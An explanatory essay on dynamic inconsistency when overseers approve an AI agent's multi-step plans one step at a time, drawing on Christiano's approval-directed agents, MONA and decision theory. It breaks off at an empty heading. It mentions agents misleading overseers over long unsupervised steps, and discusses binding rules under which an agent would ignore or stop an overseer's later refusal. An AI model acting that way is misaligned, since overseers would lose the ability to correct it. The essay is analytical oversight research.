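# Dynamic inconsistency in step-by-step approval of multi-step plans

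## How step-by-step approval works, and what a plan asks of it

An approval-directed agent is an AI agent that, at each step, takes the action it expects its overseer to rate highest. The overseer may be one person, a group, or a person working with software assistants. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people want), proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Under step-by-step approval, the overseer rates each action when it is due and makes no binding decision about later actions.

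Many plans pay off only if someone completes them. An overseer who approves the first step and later refuses the next can leave things worse than before the plan began. Philosophers and economists recognize the same problem in human decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes how each choice in a series can seem well suited to a person's concerns even though the series as a whole serves those concerns badly.

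### The decision rule

*Approval directed agents*, Christiano's essay as it appears on the reference site Arbital, explains the rule through Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, the agent. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If r_t(a) is Hugh's rating of action a at step t, Arthur picks the a that maximises E[r_t(a)], the average of the ratings Hugh might give, each weighted by how likely Arthur thinks it is. Arthur compares only the actions available at step t, and step t + 1 affects his choice only through whatever Hugh has in mind when he rates them.

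Arthur usually predicts Hugh's ratings instead of asking for them. In the easiest version of the proposal, Arthur contains a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For every available action, Arthur uses this system to predict how Hugh would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Because most ratings are hypothetical, one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give after deliberating for far longer than would be practical.

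An agent that pursues an outcome, such as winning at chess, looks for moves that win, including moves no human would have understood. Arthur looks for moves that Hugh thinks are good, so a move has to look good to both of them, and the weaker judgement sets the limit. Christiano accepts this limit, partly because Hugh can call on computers, assistants and long reflection, and partly because mistakes do less damage. If engineers specify an outcome slightly wrong, a capable agent works hard for the wrong thing and has a reason to hide this, whereas if Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a poor worker and someone will probably notice.

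A more important difference for plans is that an agent pursuing an outcome has the same reason to take step two as it had to take step one, because both lead to the goal. Arthur has no such reason. After step one, it compares the available actions by the ratings it now expects from Hugh, so Hugh's earlier approval matters only to the extent that Hugh still takes it into account. Christiano lists this among the advantages of approval-direction, which he writes "involves only extremely minimal commitments", and nobody has to decide about a situation before it arises. He is right that this protects against locking in a bad decision, but it also means that nothing protects a good decision from being reversed when the work is half done.

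### What a rating of step one assumes about step two

Under this rule, Hugh has to do much of the looking ahead. Christiano advises him to rate action a above action b whenever he expects a to have better consequences. But the consequences of a first step depend on the steps that follow. For example, digging a foundation is good if someone then builds a house on it, but bad if the hole is left to fill with rain. So Hugh cannot rate the first of three steps without guessing what the second and third will be.

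The continuation is the overseer's guess about what will happen after the step under review. Daniel Filan describes one possible continuation in a podcast interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind (Filan, 2025). They discuss MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method close to Christiano's proposal. The agent learns to maximise only its reward for the current step, while the human's rating of that step takes the long run into account. Filan suggests that raters might ask how well they would do if they took over after the AI's step. Lindner replies that this is one version of the idea, but that the human only has to judge how good the step was, without actually taking over.

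Hugh might also suppose that Arthur will carry out the plan Hugh has in mind, or that Arthur will do at step two whatever the overseer of that day rates highest, which is what the decision rule implies. The same first step can look excellent if Hugh imagines finishing the job himself and reckless if he imagines a reluctant overseer rating the rest of it. Read strictly, Christiano's instruction to rate by expected consequences requires Hugh to use the continuation he expects, but nothing in the rule stops him from using a more favorable one.

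Filan doubts that Hugh could avoid the problem by not guessing at all, because an overseer who never pictures how actions lead to results will have trouble steering an agent towards good ones. Lindner agrees that there is a trade-off. When the rating depends more on a simulated future, the agent can achieve more, but a misleading future can also corrupt the rating more. He does not claim to have a general method for choosing the rating.

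### Ratings with foresight and ratings with hindsight

So far Hugh has rated actions before seeing their results. Christiano also allows Hugh to rate them afterward, most clearly in the version of his proposal where Arthur cannot use a verbal definition of approval and has to learn from examples.

In that version, Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of what it observes at each step and how much approval each action has at each step. At step T, it takes the action a with the highest expected value of approval_T(a). It then moves to the next step and records a new observation. Hugh may enter a value for any action at any step, including an action Arthur never took. Arthur updates its model and the cycle repeats. A clever enough Arthur eventually learns that approval_T(a) refers to the number Hugh will enter retroactively, so when it acts, it is predicting a number that Hugh may not enter until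 much later.

Under foresight ratings, Hugh has to guess how the plan will continue, but hindsight ratings shift much of that guessing to Arthur. Suppose Hugh rates step one only after he has refused step two. He sees a job abandoned in the middle and may well give step one a low mark. If Arthur had foreseen this, it would not have taken step one. But to foresee it, Arthur has to predict its own later actions and Hugh's reactions to them. Christiano notes in passing that Arthur's expectation "depends on his self-predictions". Christiano calls the learning version promising but would not want to use it when the stakes are high.

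Hindsight can also distort the ratings. In an example from the same Arbital essay, Arthur is considering whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action turns out best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01. Arthur therefore drives, however bad a collapse would be, because the ratings reflect only which action is best and not by how much.

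Christiano suggests two repairs and would probably use both. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that was best *ex ante*, given what Arthur could know at the time. He can also scale the ratings to the stakes. If a safe crossing earns 1, a collapse earns 0 and a detour earns 0.995, the detour beats the crossing, whose expected rating is 0.99. An overseer reviewing a half-finished plan must similarly decide whether to mark down its first step for a refusal that nobody could have predicted when the agent took it.

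### What counts as one step

The decision rule doesn't set how much work a single action contains. In his essay, Christiano leans towards very small actions. For example, Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move. By thinking hard about each of billions of these tiny decisions, he could produce a system much smarter than himself.

Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a later proposal that is close to runnable code. Each time the system needs to act, a learning algorithm proposes an action as a string of bits. In 99% of cases, the system carries it out. In the remaining 1%, a second algorithm may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge, with help from further approval-directed agents, and the system requests a new proposal without having acted. Each score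 applies to a single string, and the procedure has no step for deciding on the string that comes after it. The agent may write notes for its own later use, but the operator rates writing a note like any other action, and a note such as "now do step two" does not commit anyone to taking or approving that step.

In his conversation with Filan, Lindner suggests using larger steps. On a research task, a human might let the agent work for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, rather than let it work for a day and judge the final result. He advises choosing the longest step within which the system cannot cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people cannot recover. Longer steps give the agent room to find better strategies, but also more ways to mislead, since it can use many more tricks over ten unsupervised steps than over one.

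Step size also determines how many chances there are to stop a plan partway. An overseer who rates a week's work as one action cannot approve only half of a plan that fits within the week, whereas approval can lapse at dozens of points if the overseer rates the same week hour by hour. Lindner's advice guards against harm done within a step, but it does not address the loss from stopping between two steps that are each harmless by his standard. Steps long enough to contain every plan would remove that loss, along with most of the supervision that made the scheme attractive.

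### A plan that stops halfway

Suppose a company wants to replace an old computer system. An approval-directed agent manages the work, and the head of operations is its overseer. Step one shuts off part of the old system to make way for the new one. Step two, moving to the new system, is expensive and temporarily disrupts everyone's work.

In spring the overseer believes that the finished replacement is well worth the cost, and rates step one highly on the assumption that step two will follow. The agent shuts off that part of the old system. In summer it is time for step two. The cost is now immediate, and the overseer would rather struggle on for the moment than pay it. The overseer rates "leave things as they are" above "move", and the agent follows the higher rating. The company now has a crippled old system and no new one, and would have been better off never starting.

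The agent made no error, since it took the highest-rated action both times. The problem is that the overseer's two rankings conflict. In spring, the overseer ranked finishing first, never starting second and stopping halfway last. By summer, never starting was no longer an option, and the overseer preferred stopping halfway to finishing.

Such a reversal can have ordinary causes. A drawback may weigh more when it is near, or a colleague with other priorities may have taken over the ratings. Christiano also warns that thinking harder might itself change an overseer's priorities, and he wants overseers to become wiser and better informed over time, so Hugh may judge step two by different standards than he used for step one.

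A plan is a series of actions, with a choice for each situation the planner expects. For example, a company might plan to shut off the old part, test the new system, move if the test succeeds, and restore the old part if it fails. A policy is a complete rule that gives an action for every situation the agent could meet, including situations that never arise. A policy for the same company would also cover what the agent should do if someone else had already shut off the old part. Decision theorists often draw such problems as a tree, with one kind of branching point for choices and another for chance events. A plan specifies one branch at each choice point the planner expects to reach, and a policy specifies one at every choice point.

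Dynamic inconsistency occurs when an overseer judges a plan best at the start but no longer does when a later step falls due, even though the plan provided for everything that has happened since. The last condition is essential because people often have good reason to abandon a plan. If the supplier of the new system goes bankrupt in June and no one had allowed for that, refusing the move in July is sensible. Turning back after a failed test is also consistent if the plan called for it. But if the overseer decided in spring to go ahead even at the top of the estimated price, and then refuses when the price comes in there, the overseer is being inconsistent, despite having learned the price in the meantime.

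Few plans list every contingency, so it can be hard to tell whether an overseer is responding to news or has had a change of heart. A useful test is to imagine asking the overseer at the start, "If this happens, should the agent still go on?" If the overseer would have said no, the later refusal is a revision they would have endorsed then. If they would have said yes, their judgement has shifted. The hardest cases are those where expected news makes the planned action look pointless, as in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about paying after an unlucky coin toss.

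There are four main views on what to do about dynamic inconsistency. Christiano thinks a coherent overseer is enough, because the steps such an overseer rates highly lead to overall behaviour that the overseer would approve of. The second view is that, before approving step one, the overseer must either predict the later ratings or make a commitment that rules out or penalises refusing step two. The third is that the overseer should approve a whole policy at the outset and the agent should follow it from then on. The fourth is that the later judgement should be final, so an overseer can still refuse step two when it falls due.

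## The view that a coherent overseer is enough

Christiano claims in one sentence of his essay on Arbital that a coherent overseer is enough, but he was writing about something smaller than replacing a computer system. He supports the claim by analogy with steps that each maximise some quantity X and together produce behaviour that maximises X. He does not prove the claim or define "coherent".

Christiano was answering a worry about how Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings. To make a prediction, Arthur has to keep choosing which calculation to run next. If Arthur chooses a calculation because it will improve the prediction, then Arthur is pursuing a goal, which the design was meant to avoid. Christiano replies that Hugh's approval can guide these choices too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. But a long calculation is worth starting only if Arthur finishes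 it, so here too the separately approved steps must together complete the whole task.

Christiano thinks an agent that needs approval for each step of its thinking might serve Hugh better than one that simply maximises his approval. Hugh will rate some bad actions highly because he misunderstands them, and an agent that maximises his ratings might find and take those actions. The agent that needs approval for each step wouldn't look for them, because Hugh would not approve of the search. Hugh can't approve every low-level step, though, because consulting him about moving data from one register to another would mean moving more data. At that level Arthur just follows instructions and rules of thumb, which someone may have chosen because they tend to produce approved actions.

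The argument doesn't depend on the steps being mental, and the best case for it is the comparison with agents that pursue goals, which also act one step at a time. A chess program picks a move, waits for the reply and picks again, without committing to move twenty. It can still carry out a plan. Its moves fit together because it scores every position by the same standard and chooses each move on the assumption that it will keep doing so. If Hugh also rates by one fixed standard and takes his own later ratings into account, Arthur's steps should fit together for the same reason. Anyone who thinks a plan can never be carried out through separate approvals would have to say the same about every agent that chooses its actions one at a time.

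### The claim as a result about decision trees

For a decision tree with a finite number of points, the claim can be made exact and proved. Let a history h be the record of every action and every piece of news so far. Let U be a utility function, which gives each complete path through the tree a number, higher for paths that Hugh likes better. Suppose Hugh rates action a at history h by

r(h, a) = E[U | h, a, c]

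The right-hand side is the average utility of the paths that are still possible, weighted by how likely Hugh thinks each one is, given that h has happened, that Arthur now does a, and that the continuation c follows. Arthur takes the action with the highest r. The steps Arthur takes then form a plan that was best at the start, provided that four conditions hold:

1. Hugh uses the same utility function at every step.
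2. Hugh's beliefs change only by conditioning on what he learns, and he forgets nothing.
3. The continuation that Hugh assumes is the one that Arthur will follow.
4. A choice at h affects only outcomes that come after h.

Conditioning is the standard rule for learning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines it, a person who becomes certain of something should then believe everything else as strongly as they previously did supposing that thing was true. If Hugh thought in spring that a successful test would make the new system 90% likely to work, then after a successful test he should be 90% confident that it will work.

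The proof uses backward induction, which means starting at the end of the tree and working back. At a last choice nothing follows, so the highest-rated action is simply the one with the highest expected utility. Now take an earlier choice h, and suppose that from every later history h′ the highest-rated steps already do as well as any plan could. Call the expected utility they achieve from there V(h′). If Arthur does a now and then follows some other plan, the expected utility is the sum, over all the histories h′ that might come next, of P(h′ | h, a) times what that plan achieves from h′. No plan achieves more than V(h′) from h′, so the total cannot exceed

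Σ P(h′ | h, a) · V(h′)

This total equals Hugh's rating of a, because he assumes that the highest-rated steps will follow. So if Arthur takes the highest-rated action, he does at least as well from h as any plan could. The same reasoning applies to the choice before h, and so on back to the first choice.

All four conditions are needed. Because U is constant, the V(h′) that Hugh anticipates in spring is the same number he will act on in summer. Conditioning makes his spring forecast a weighted average of his possible summer judgements. The right continuation makes the rating equal to the sum. Because choices don't affect what came before them, P(h′ | h, a) is the same whatever Arthur would do at h′, so improving one branch of the tree cannot make another worse. Ties are not a problem, since two actions that tie at h′ are worth the same from every earlier point.

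This is a familiar result in economics. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, describes the standard case, in which a person's attitude to risk stays fixed and their beliefs follow the conditioning rule. Whatever is best at a later decision point is then also best as judged from any earlier one, so economists can solve such problems by working backwards. Conversely, a plan that was best at the start is still best at any later point the person has some chance of reaching.

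### A worked example

Suppose the company's plan allows for turning back. In spring the agent can shut off part of the old system or leave it alone. In summer the supplier quotes a price for the new one, which Hugh thinks has a 70% chance of being low and a 30% chance of being high. The agent then either moves to the new system or restores the old part. Hugh gives 100 to moving at the low price, −30 to moving at the high price, −10 to shutting off the old part and then restoring it, and 0 to never starting. There are five possible plans:

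| Plan | Expected utility in spring |
|---|---|
| Never start | 0 |
| Shut off, then move at either price | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−30) = 61 |
| Shut off, then move if the price is low and restore if it is high | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67 |
| Shut off, then restore if the price is low and move if it is high | 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−30) = −16 |
| Shut off, then restore at either price | −10 |

The best plan is to move only at the low price. Suppose that Hugh rates one step at a time and never approves a plan. In summer, he rates restoring at −10 whatever the price, and he rates moving at 100 if the price is low and −30 if it is high. He knows this in spring, so he rates shutting off the old part at 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67, against 0 for leaving it alone. The agent shuts it off and later follows the best plan, including restoring it if the price is high.

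Each condition has its own way of failing:

- If the disruption weighs more once it is near, and in summer Hugh takes 120 points off moving, he restores the old part even at the low price and the company ends up at −10 by his spring standard.
- If Hugh reads a low price in summer as a sign that the supplier is about to fail, although in spring he would have drawn no such conclusion, he refuses to move in the very case he had planned for.
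- If Hugh rates the first step at 67 while a less willing overseer is going to refuse the move at either price, he approves a step that is really worth −10.
- If the supplier can foresee what Hugh would do at the high price, and offers the low price mainly to customers who would have paid the high one, his refusal at the high price makes the low price less likely.

### How much coherence asks of real overseers

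The four conditions apply only if Hugh has a utility function, and he may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells John Broome's version of the story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, without changing his mind about anything, reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back there is definitely worse than never setting out, because the trust between father and son is already damaged. An overseer weighing, say, privacy against safety could approve a bad pair of steps in the same way.

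The very small steps that Christiano favours create another problem. In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, from the same encyclopedia entry, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to go up. At the top he has ten million dollars and is in such pain that he would rather have stayed at 0. No utility function fits these preferences, because they are circular. An overseer who approves a long series of cuts to a safety margin, each too small to notice, is in much the same position, and rating each cut more carefully won't help.

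An overseer with a complete ranking and steady values can also fail because of how it handles unknown odds. In Siniscalchi's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. A green ball pays 1. If the ball isn't green, the player learns this and then bets on amber or blue, and a correct bet also pays 1. Suppose the player judges each option by its worst possible odds. At the start, the best plan is to bet on blue, because blue and green together make up exactly two thirds of the balls, while amber and green together might make up only one third. Once the player learns that the ball isn't green, amber has at least a one in three chance, but there may be no blue balls, so the player abandons the plan and bets on amber.

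Nothing unexpected happened, and the player's tastes didn't change. The trouble arises because the player judges by the worst case, while the formula for r takes an average. Many people would want such caution in someone who supervises a powerful machine. In *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty*, Hammond and Zank ask how far the rules of expected utility can be derived from principles about behaviour in decision trees, including consistency. To the extent that they can, requiring an overseer to be coherent in every possible tree means requiring them to maximise expected utility.

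If Hugh is tired and lowers every mark by the same amount, say 0.2, Arthur's choice doesn't change, because Arthur compares only the actions available at the same step. But tired people tend to give lower marks to actions that would make more work for them. In the company's case that action is the move, so tiredness has the same effect as a change in the utility function.

With several raters, the group can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose a panel of two must choose between a benefit of 10 in month five and a benefit of 14 in month six. The patient member values a benefit 10% less for each month of waiting, the impatient one 50% less, and the panel adds their valuations. At the start, the smaller benefit scores 6.2 and the larger one 7.7, so the panel plans to wait for the larger. In month five, the smaller benefit scores 20 and the larger one 19.6, so the panel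 takes the smaller. Neither member has changed their mind. The impatient member hardly cared about either benefit while both were far off, so the patient member's preference decided the original plan.

Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if a group's members differ at all in their patience, every method of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time, unless it follows only one member or sometimes passes over an option that would have been better for everyone. They also show that voting in such a group can produce cycles. In their earlier laboratory study, *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), three quarters of the people who acted as "social planners" for a group favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

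The panel of two could stick with the larger benefit in month five by continuing to measure every delay from the first day. But the impatient member would have almost no influence by then, and the panel would no longer be reporting what its members currently think, which is what step-by-step approval requires.

Replacing a rater does not necessarily break a plan. A successor with the same values and a full record of what the first rater knew meets the conditions as well as the first rater would have. In practice, a successor usually has different priorities and an incomplete record.

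Better tools are a harder case because they may do more than give Hugh new facts to condition on. They may also show him a possibility he had never considered, for which he has no earlier degree of belief. The *Decision Theory* entry describes a proposed rule for such cases, Reverse Bayesianism, under which the possibilities a person already knew about keep their relative probabilities. Other philosophers reject the rule, so there is no agreed standard of coherence for an overseer who keeps becoming aware of new possibilities. If Hugh refuses the move because of a danger nobody had thought of in spring, he isn't being dynamically inconsistent, but the company is still left with part of its old system switched off.

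Arthur's internal decisions, the ones Christiano was writing about, are in some ways an easier case, because Hugh's imagined deliberation lasts a few hours and his values have little time to drift. The difficulty is the number of decisions. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) that one person going about the day considers several plans a second, and that useful AI work would probably take billions or trillions of such evaluations. No human can make that many, so a learned substitute for Hugh has to. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute's evaluations differ from the real Hugh's, a problem he takes from Abram Demski, and he doesn't claim to have an answer.

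A substitute might well be more coherent than Hugh, since it doesn't get tired and engineers can keep it fixed. Arthur's inner steps would then add up to the best plan by the substitute's standard. If that standard differs from Hugh's, coherence only makes Arthur better at carrying out a plan that is wrong by Hugh's standard. And if Hugh still rates Arthur's outward actions, Arthur has two overseers who may disagree.

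### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found that some careful reasoners can be dynamically inconsistent even when their values stay the same and they learn nothing new. These reasoners follow causal decision theory, on which people should judge an act by what it would bring about and treat whatever it cannot influence as settled. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021), Schwarz calls a plan choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all the possible plans, and implementable if it would be rational to take each of its steps when the time comes. He describes a plan that is choosable but not implementable.

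The case has two stages. A predictor has put $100 in a closed box if she foresaw that the player would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. A second box is open and has nothing in it. The player takes the closed box or both boxes, or lets a coin decide. The predictor always foresees which of these three the player will choose, but not how the coin will land. Then, before seeing inside the closed box, the player bets on whether she correctly predicted the number of boxes taken. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The payoffs, averaged over the coin where there is one, are:

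| Plan | If she predicted one box | If she predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet she was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet she was wrong | $125 | $25 |

In the version of the theory that Schwarz prefers, a choice must still look best to someone who has settled on it, and if several options pass this test, the player must take the most profitable one. The plan of taking one box and betting that the predictor was right fails the test. Someone who has settled on it expects her to have predicted one box, and if she did, taking both boxes and betting against her pays $175 instead of $125. Every other plan fails too, except tossing the coin and betting that she was wrong, which is worth $75 on average.

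Suppose instead that the player makes the two choices separately. Someone who has taken one box is sure that the predictor foresaw it, and so bets that the prediction was right. A player who anticipates this bet and a correct prediction expects $125 from taking one box and $25 from taking both, and so takes one box. The player therefore doesn't carry out the only choosable plan, which was to toss the coin. In another of Schwarz's examples, the player takes the first step of the only choosable plan and then has reason to drop the second.

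An approval-directed agent with such an overseer would also depart from the plan its overseer would have picked. But the player who chooses step by step makes $125, while the one who picks a whole plan can expect only $75. Schwarz explains that the predictor puts the step-by-step player in a better situation because that player can rationally intend to take one box. A player who could bind their later choice at the first stage should not do so. In his earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he argues that the mismatch is not a flaw in the theory. Someone choosing now has no direct control over a later choice and should treat it like another person's choice, whereas ranking whole plans assumes control over both the present and later choices.

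This case is consistent with the backward-induction result, but only if the condition on effects is read strictly. Taking one box doesn't put money in the box, but it is very good evidence that the money is there. The player's estimate of what is in the box therefore depends on which option they have settled on, and the proof assumes that it doesn't. An overseer who simply counted the act as evidence would give the top rating, $125, to taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, whether they rated whole plans or individual steps. So "coherent" has to cover steady values, proper learning, and how Hugh reasons about facts that his choices reveal but do not cause.

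Schwarz also has a result that supports the coherence view. Under a more permissive theory, which accepts any option that still looks best to someone who has settled on it, choosable plans are implementable except in some odd cases. His proof assumes that the agent knows what it would later choose after each present act, much as Hugh has to know the continuation.

Breaking the plan doesn't always help, however. In a comment on Schwarz's post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a player who picks one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a circle. A predictor has left empty the box she expects the player to end up with. She has put $100 in the box after it and a bill for $100 in the box before it. Whatever the player believes about their own next move, causal decision theory values swapping at $40 more than keeping, so the player pays $60 and ends up with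 an empty box. Nobody would choose that as a plan, since the player could have taken the same box for nothing at the start. Schwarz replied that the example may fall outside the conditions he had set, but he found it worrying. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he went on to discuss a paper by Gallow and one by Oesterheld and Conitzer, both of which suggest that causal decision theory gives bad advice in some sequences of choices. Few overseers will face a predictor this good, so circular preferences and divided panels are usually the larger threat in practice.

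### Stability that the agent inherits

Christiano observes that an agent that wants X will generally want to keep wanting X, and he asks whether approval-directed behaviour can be stable in the same way. He answers that the agent inherits its stability or instability from its overseer, but he does not claim that Hugh will be coherent. Hugh decides whether Arthur stays approval-directed, because Hugh approves or disapproves of any action that would change how Arthur makes decisions. Christiano expects Hugh to change as he grows wiser while his values stay the same, and regards this as an advantage. He also wants the changes to be gradual, because small changes are easier to predict and Hugh can make each one with help from his existing assistants.

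This fairly answers the charge that approval-direction adds an instability of its own. Apart from mistakes in prediction, Arthur's plans are about as consistent as Hugh's judgements. But whether a plan stays consistent depends a good deal on what "wiser" means. The backward-induction argument still holds if Hugh becomes wiser by learning facts while his values stay fixed, but if his values change, he may abandon a plan he began earlier.

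Christiano adds that an agent built from approval-directed parts differs from a single approval-directed agent, because the whole may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. He also counts this as an advantage, but it weakens the sense in which Hugh "would approve" of the overall behaviour. The proof shows that the finished plan is best by Hugh's utility function, even if Hugh could not tell this by looking at the whole plan.

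Because Hugh has power over Arthur's design, he can also protect a plan from his own later ratings. In spring he can approve a change that will make Arthur complete the move at the low price, however Hugh would rate the move in summer. The plan would then depend on that change, and Hugh's ratings could be as incoherent as before.

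## The view that plans need prediction or commitment

Economists call this kind of arrangement precommitment, in which someone acts now to remove or penalize a later option. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, explained why people need it. He argued that someone who plans their spending for years ahead and is free to reconsider will generally not keep to the plan, even if their income and desires turn out as expected. Someone who fails to foresee this ends up a spendthrift. Those who foresee it can precommit, or they can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning.

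On this view, Hugh can rate step one without first becoming coherent. He treats his later ratings as a fact about the future, like the weather, and decides in spring what to do about them.

### Why a plan loses its appeal as it comes due

People usually give a future benefit less weight than a present one, and Strotz saw that it matters whether the weight depends on the date itself or on how far away it is. He might value champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, which is as good a reason in June as in August. But in June he might also care less about the day because it is further off, and that weight changes as the day approaches.

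Strotz wrote the value, at date τ, of a course of consumption C(t) as

Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is the weight of a date that lies t − τ away. With a fixed stock to spread over time, the person does best when a little more consumption would add the same weighted satisfaction at every remaining date. Otherwise they could gain by moving some consumption from one date to another. The weights change as the dates get closer, and the old division stays best only if they all change in the same proportion. That always holds only if λ(t) = k^t for some constant k, which means discounting the future at a constant rate. Someone who discounts this way divides their money between 1957 and 1958 the same way in 1956 as they would in 1957.

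Few people seem to discount at a constant rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments on humans and other animals that suggest people often prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are far off, but switch when the small one is close. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes someone who would rather spend today's spare money than save it for retirement, but sincerely wants to save out of the next paycheck. Someone who discounted at a constant rate would want to spend the next paycheck too.

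### The system replacement in numbers

Suppose that in the company's plan to replace its computer system, shutting off part of the old system costs 1 in spring, moving to the new one costs 6 in summer, and the new system brings a benefit of 10 in autumn. Hugh halves everything that is not immediate. In spring the whole plan is worth

−1 + ½(−6 + 10) = +1

so he approves step one. In summer, moving is worth

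−6 + ½(10) = −1

Leaving things as they are is worth 0, so he refuses to move, and the company has lost the 1 it spent in spring. The example leaves out any further trouble from a half-dismantled system.

Nothing surprised Hugh, but his weights changed. In spring he gave summer and autumn equal weight because both were in the future, but in summer he gave the immediate cost twice the weight of the autumn benefit. The backward-induction proof requires him to use the same utility function throughout, and he didn't. If he discounted by a constant factor k each season, the rest of the plan would be worth k(−6 + 10k) in spring and −6 + 10k in summer. These always have the same sign, so he would never start the plan and then refuse to finish it. With k = 0.9 he would approve both steps. With k = 0.5 the whole plan would be worth −1.5 in spring, and he would reject step one.

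How much Hugh loses depends on how he handles the reversal. If he is naive, he chooses the plan that looks best at each point without asking whether he will stick to it, so he approves step one, refuses step two and ends up at −1.

If he is sophisticated, he works backwards. He predicts his summer choice, rules out every plan that depends on a different choice, and picks the best of the rest. This rules out completing the replacement, so he values step one at −1 and leaves the system alone, which is worth 0.

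If he is resolute, he picks the plan that is best by his spring standard and carries it out in summer, even though he would then rather not. This gives him +1 by his spring standard. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that a sophisticated chooser adapts the plan to the choice he will make later, while a resolute one makes the later choice that the plan requires.

A sophisticated Hugh can do better if he can bind himself. Suppose that in spring he can pay a fee f to guarantee the move. The plan is then worth 1 − f, while never starting is worth 0, so binding step two is worth any fee up to 1. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), the philosopher Edward McClennen describes a similar case, in which someone pays an agent a small fee to carry out written instructions that nobody can revoke.

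Cheaper methods may work too. A contract could make the company pay a penalty of slightly more than 1 for refusing the move. In summer, Hugh would then prefer moving, which he values at −1, to refusing. If all goes as expected, the company never pays the penalty. Hugh could instead pay slightly more than 1 of the summer cost in spring, as a nonrefundable deposit. The company would then owe just under 5 in summer, and half of the autumn benefit is enough to outweigh that. The deposit lowers the plan's spring value from 1 to about ½, because Hugh no longer halves that part of the cost.

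### Ulysses and the rope

The best-known precommitment is that of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens sing without following them to his death. He had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to let him go. Strotz opened his article with the story, and the social theorist Jon Elster named two books after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this use of force from incentives that give the later self a reason to cooperate. Hugh's penalty clause is an incentive, since he can still stop the move by paying. Changing the agent's code so that it ignores his summer rating is more like the use of force.

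McClennen points out two ways to read the story. The song may overpower Ulysses, as an addictive drug might, or it may simply bring him to a time when he prefers something else. If someone drugs or deceives an overseer, few people would object to an agent that ignores the resulting rating. But Hugh is sober and well informed in summer, and he means what he says, so the case for binding him has to rest on something other than impaired judgment.

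### Four kinds of overseer

These strategies correspond to different ways of rating steps:

| Overseer | Step one | Step two | Result by the spring standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes follow-through | Approves, at +1 | Refuses | −1 |
| Forecasts later ratings | Rejects, at −1 | Never comes due | 0 |
| Honours earlier approvals | Approves, at +1 | Approves | +1 |
| Makes approval of the plan binding, for a fee f | Approves if f is below 1 | The agent carries it out regardless | 1 − f |

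An overseer who assumes follow-through can repeat the mistake with every new project and lose another 1 each time.

An overseer who forecasts doesn't need to be certain that he or a successor will approve the move. If he puts the probability at p, step one is worth −1 + 2p, so he should approve it when p is above ½. This method requires no extra power over the agent and works equally well when a colleague will do the summer rating, but it does require a good forecast. If he is too pessimistic, he turns down plans that would have gone through, and if he is too optimistic, he does no better than the naive overseer.

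An overseer who honours earlier approvals has to change what a rating means. Christiano advises Hugh to rate actions by the consequences he expects, and in summer the move scores −1 on that basis. To rate it above leaving things alone, Hugh has to treat the rating itself as an act, as a politician might vote for a bill because they promised to support it. He can do this without pretending to like the move. Andreou treats preferences as comparative judgements that a person's choices need not reveal, because someone may follow through on an earlier plan without reconsidering it. The spring overseer also has to know that the summer one will honour the approval, because approving step one is a naive choice if a colleague takes over and does not feel bound by it.

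With a binding rule, Hugh needs no strength of will. But he can still change the agent's design, and in summer he would happily approve a change that releases him from the move. The rule works only if the agent, or someone else, stops him. In the lines of the *Odyssey* that Strotz quotes, Ulysses asks the crew to tighten his bonds if he begs for release. An agent that held Hugh to the rule in this way would no longer be approval-directed on this matter, and Hugh would lose the minimal commitments that Christiano counted among the design's advantages.

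### What happens when conditions change

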